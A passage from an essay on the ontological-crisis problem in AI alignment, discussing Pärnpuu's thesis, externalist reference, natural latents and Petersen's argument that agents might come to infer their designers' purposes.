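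*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, cites de Blanc and about sixty other works, a few of them by philosophers. It cites Robert Nozick, Allan Gibbard and William Harper on decision theory, and Thomas Nagel for *The View from Nowhere*. It does not cite Ernest Nagel, Carnap, Kuhn, Feyerabend or the literature on ontology matching. Gibbard and Harper's paper appeared in a volume co-edited by Clifford Hooker, who helped turn Schaffner's account of reduction into a scale.

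Some of the missing work bears directly on the claim in *Embedded Agency* that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, such as those with tables and chairs, so people can keep their values when their knowledge of the low level changes radically. Dai gave much the same explanation for his physics students. A footnote in the survey adds that the authors would also like to be able to say what happens to values if the high level changes radically. Reclassifying planets and whales changed the high level, since neither reclassification depended on what anything is made of.

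Alignment researchers read outside their field when they ask what human values are. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* draws on emotion research and moral psychology for a definition. Some also use the history of science. *Value systematization*, a forum post, compares bringing values under simpler, broader ones to treating Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. But Kuhn denied that Newton's laws are simply a special case of Einstein's, because he thought "mass" meant something different in each theory. If he was right, people who seem only to be bringing a value under a broader one might also be changing what it means.

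At least one philosopher, Petersen (2016), reached the problem without drawing on de Blanc. His *Superintelligence as superethical* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that an AI might undergo "the equivalent of a scientific revolution involving a change in its basic ontology", and doesn't cite de Blanc.

### Pärnpuu's division of the problem

Rao Pärnpuu's 2016 master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, cites de Blanc, along with Feyerabend, Fodor and Ernest Nagel. Pärnpuu wants a system's goals to have the same effect after its ontology changes. He argues that earlier writers treated this as one problem when it is several, which need different tools. Some changes alter the model's granularity (its level of detail), and others alter the context in which the agent works.

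| Change | One of Pärnpuu's examples | What he thinks the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: simple reduction | Heat as the motion of molecules | A bridge law |
| Granularity: multiple realizability | Blue eyes from different combinations of genes | More observation, and sometimes an understanding of the theories |
| Granularity: incommensurability | Newton's mass and Einstein's | An understanding of the theories |
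| Environmental context | A language program discovers punctuation | Simulations that compare the old and new models |
| Social context | The meaning of "person" changes | Observation of how people speak and behave |

Pärnpuu ranks the three granularity problems, from easiest to hardest, as simple reduction, multiple realizability and incommensurability. Multiple realizability is harder than simple reduction because an agent that knows only one of the gene combinations for blue eyes won't realize that there are others. He considers incommensurability the hardest because he agrees with Feyerabend that neither logic nor further observation will take an agent from the old concepts to the new ones. The agent would have to understand the theories, and Pärnpuu leaves open what understanding is and whether a machine can have it.

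This ranking, like the scale from smooth reduction to elimination, is a poor guide to how hard it is to keep a goal. Impetus belongs in the hardest class, yet the gunner could aim for momentum despite Feyerabend's argument.

To illustrate environmental context, Pärnpuu modifies de Blanc's corridor into a grid of four rows with four squares each. The agent sees the grid but can move only left and right along its own row. Its goal is to reach the right end, which it can do from any row. Then the first row becomes five squares long while the agent is in the second row. The agent can't reach the new rightmost square, and Pärnpuu says only that it isn't obvious what would happen.

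De Blanc's method does give an answer if each state is a square that the agent can occupy. The second row hasn't changed, so the old and new models are the same, and de Blanc's second condition requires φ to match up their squares. The agent therefore goes to the end of its own row. This is correct only if "the right end" meant the end of the row rather than the edge of the world, and nobody could tell these readings apart while all the rows were the same length.

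Pärnpuu gives a more practical example, in which an agent drives people to work to help the economy grow. The agent then learns astrophysics, and on a cosmic scale one commute matters almost not at all. Pärnpuu thinks the agent should leave the rest of the universe out of its decisions. But a language program that has worked only with letters and then discovers punctuation should start using it, because punctuation can change what a sentence means. He says the original intent behind the goal should decide whether an agent ignores a wider context or adopts it. To put this into practice, he suggests that the agent run simulations with each model and keep the one with the higher success rate.

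That test needs a measure of success that works in both models. The language program has one, because it can compare its texts with human texts before and after it learns about commas. Pärnpuu acknowledges that his method requires goals of this kind, and that a faulty measure might still return results. But an agent in an ontological crisis has lost its measure, so it can't use the test. The test can also select the wrong model. A robot that compared its success under two definitions of "coin" would keep the one that includes forgeries, because the jar is fuller under that definition.

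Observation helps more with social concepts than with physics, because people's behavior partly determines what a social concept covers. But an agent in the early United States that learned who counted as a person by watching how people treated one another would have learned to exclude slaves. People sometimes treat civilians' lives as less important in wartime, and Pärnpuu warns that a far more capable agent that learned to do the same could cause much more harm. He is also wary of giving the agent idealized definitions instead, since nobody can be sure that people would want to live in the resulting world, and he doesn't choose between the two approaches.

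Pärnpuu then adds "warrantless goals", which turn out to have no foundation, such as finding the sister of someone who has none. In another example, medieval programmers who believe that witches cause disease build an agent to eradicate witches and measure its success by the level of disease. The agent kills witches as effectively as it can until it notices that this has no effect on disease. Pärnpuu finds it hard to imagine what would justify moving from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases", and suggests that the problem resembles incommensurability.

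But if success depends on the level of disease, the agent doesn't need to translate "witch". It can drop the concept, as people dropped "bad air", although by then it will have killed many innocent people. The missing sister is a harder case because the goal doesn't indicate why anyone wanted her found.

Pärnpuu takes no position on whether the whole problem has a general solution and advises researchers to start with the easier parts. He leans toward thinking the parts will eventually fit together, and notes that the human brain already copes with a wide variety of them. The brain's example is weaker evidence if Dai is right that people mostly avoid the problem by keeping their everyday model.

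The thesis uses philosophy mostly to classify changes in ontology. This classification could save an engineer from looking for a bridge law where none exists. But the philosophy provides a translation only for the easiest class, and an agent would first have to work out which class its own change belongs to. Pärnpuu admits that his simulations give only a hint about that.

### Would fixed reference keep a goal in place?

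Translating any goal raises the question of what the goal was about. Theories of reference address this question, but Pärnpuu doesn't use them. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, lists the question among three philosophical problems for AI safety, because it is unclear how to determine the content of a system's values from its physical or computational structure.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever address the general question of what an AI system's states are about. They defend externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on its history and surroundings. On this view, examining a loan-scoring program's code is not enough to find out what its output means. Kripke, Putnam and others developed externalist theories for human speakers, so Cappelen and Dever argue that the theories need to become less human-centered before anyone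 applies them to machines.

Externalism may not be enough for an agent in an ontological crisis, even though it lets a term keep its reference while every belief about the thing changes. AIXI-atomic's programmers had real carbon in mind when they wrote its utility function, so an externalist could say that its term for carbon refers to real carbon. The agent would still try to make diamonds in a universe of classical atoms that doesn't exist, because what the term refers to, though useful for describing the agent, plays no part in how it chooses its actions.

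Designers could use reference to specify the goal by writing it as "make more of whatever these stones are" and showing the agent a drawer of diamonds. The agent would then have a reason to study the stones, and learning about nuclei would improve its idea of what to make. This is an advantage over a definition in terms of classical atoms. But the stones are also gems and were dug out of the ground, so the agent has to decide whether a laboratory diamond counts as the same kind of thing.

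A term's history can also connect it to more than one thing. Suppose a bank trains a program on its own records to score loan applicants. The score might measure how likely applicants are to repay, or how likely the bank is to record that they have repaid. These will differ if the bank starts marking small unpaid debts as settled, because some borrowers will be recorded as having repaid when they haven't. A lender that wants its money back should prefer the first reading, but both fit the program's history.

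### Concepts that any good model must contain

In *Natural Latents* (2025), the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell ask which concepts are certain to be recoverable from someone else's model. They start from the problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have radically different internal structures. Their five references include Quine but not de Blanc.

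They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world. Each explains how the two parts are related by using a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly. Alice would like a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. She has this guarantee, whatever latent Bob uses to explain the relation, if and only if her latent meets two conditions:

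- Mediation: once the latent is known, observing one part gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Bob's latent has to meet only the first.

A raffle ticket torn in half is a simple example. One half is in the drum, the other is in the buyer's pocket, and both have the same number. The number is redundant because it can be read from either half. It also mediates between the halves, because someone who knows the number learns nothing about the creases in one half by looking at the other. Bob might think only about where the ticket was on the roll, but his latent has to account for the match between the halves, so it must contain enough information to recover the number.

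Alice needs redundancy because Bob could use everything about the drum half as his latent, or everything about the pocket half. Either choice trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice can recover her latent whatever Bob uses, she must be able to recover it from each half alone. A latent that combined the number with the creases in the drum half would fail, because those creases can't be read from the half in the buyer's pocket.

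The main physical example is a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any fairly large chunk of it gives a good estimate of the temperature everywhere, and distant chunks are roughly independent given the temperature.

We can apply this to an ontological crisis by giving Alice the old ontology and Bob the new one. The theorem guarantees a function from the new latent to the old one, the same direction as de Blanc's φ. A utility function defined on Alice's latent could be composed with this function to form U∘φ. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss utility functions, but their result implies that for some concepts the map de Blanc sought must exist. This partly answers Dai's doubt about principled translations, at least for a goal about something like the temperature of a gas.

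But the guarantee requires the two models to agree about the observations, and de Blanc's two corridor models disagree. An agent that starts at the left end and keeps stepping right gets the "right end" reading after three steps in the old model and four in the new one. Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to disagree about other observations, so an old concept can have the guarantee wherever the old theory predicted correctly. An agent that has just discovered its theory was wrong may need to translate its goal for the places where that theory predicted incorrectly.

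The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures in bits how much uncertainty remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

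As with the canteen's matcher, the average can be small even when the one mistake that matters remains. For example, a yes-or-no answer that is wrong one time in a hundred leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty.

An exact translation can still settle an edge case without anyone noticing. Suppose Alice and Bob predict the results of chemical tests on two chips from the same stone. Alice's latent is the substance, either diamond or glass. Bob's also includes the carbon isotope, which doesn't affect these tests. The tests on either chip reveal the substance, so Alice's latent is natural and the translation exists. Like a map based on behavior, it translates a carbon-14 diamond as "diamond" without alerting the agent that it should ask.

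People may also value something that isn't natural. Someone can identify a cut coin's alloy from either half, but can't tell from either whether the official mint or a perfect forger struck the coin. The alloy is therefore natural over the two halves. The coin's origin isn't, though it might be natural over other evidence, such as the mint's ledger and the receiving bank's receipts. But an agent that examined only coins and attached its goal to whatever translated most reliably would choose the alloy and fill the jar with forgeries.

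### Asking why the designers wanted it

A robot that knew why its owner wanted the coins would have a reason to choose between alloy and origin. Petersen argues that a superintelligent AI may come to care about such reasons on its own. His example is an agent whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Even this goal leaves many questions open, such as whether a clip only 20 nanometers long counts, or whether clips count when nobody is left to use them. Designers can't settle them all in advance, so the agent has to learn what its goal is.

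Petersen argues that an agent can make a vague final goal more specific through the same kind of reasoning that it uses to revise its beliefs. One objection is that an agent can't learn its final goal, because it would need a standard for judging one version of the goal better than another, and that standard would then be its real goal. Petersen replies that the standard can be coherence among the agent's aims and beliefs, which is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, an agent that believes a certain material doesn't exist can't coherently aim to make paperclips out of it.

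A coherent agent wants its future selves to pursue its present goals. Because software can be copied and split, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen therefore thinks the agent will also see itself as a descendant of its designers, built to pursue their goals, and will treat those goals as evidence about its own. An agent that makes paperclips, for example, can guess why people want them and will make useful ones.

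An agent that reasoned this way could use its designers' purpose when the old goal doesn't settle a case, which de Blanc's φ provides no way to do. But an agent can want its successors to serve its goals without deferring to whoever came before it, just as a man may ignore his father's will and still expect his children to follow his own. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for goals that designers can specify exactly, such as making a paperclip of a given alloy, shape and size. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond gives a goal of that sort.

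Petersen tentatively suggests that even an agent with a very simple goal might go through the scientific revolution that Bostrom described and end up with a more complicated goal, which it would have to learn. Armstrong listed the effects of an ontological crisis as dangers, but Petersen suggests that a crisis could lead such an agent to start asking what people wanted.

Designers could build an agent to look for people's reasons, whether or not it would find Petersen's argument convincing. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. An AI could therefore use the values it already knows about to infer others that people have never shown in their behavior. De Font-Reaulx writes about generalizing from a limited sample of values, not about changes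 of ontology, but edge cases seem to call for the same kind of inference. If a customer wants a diamond to wear in a ring and also wants to stay healthy, an agent could predict that she won't want one made of radioactive carbon-14, even if she has never heard of isotopes.

The agent would still have to find the customer and her health in its new model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), published the same year as de Blanc's paper, illustrates this difficulty with a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. An agent that has learned its own model has to recognize John Smith and his health in it, and the model may have no variable that matches either.
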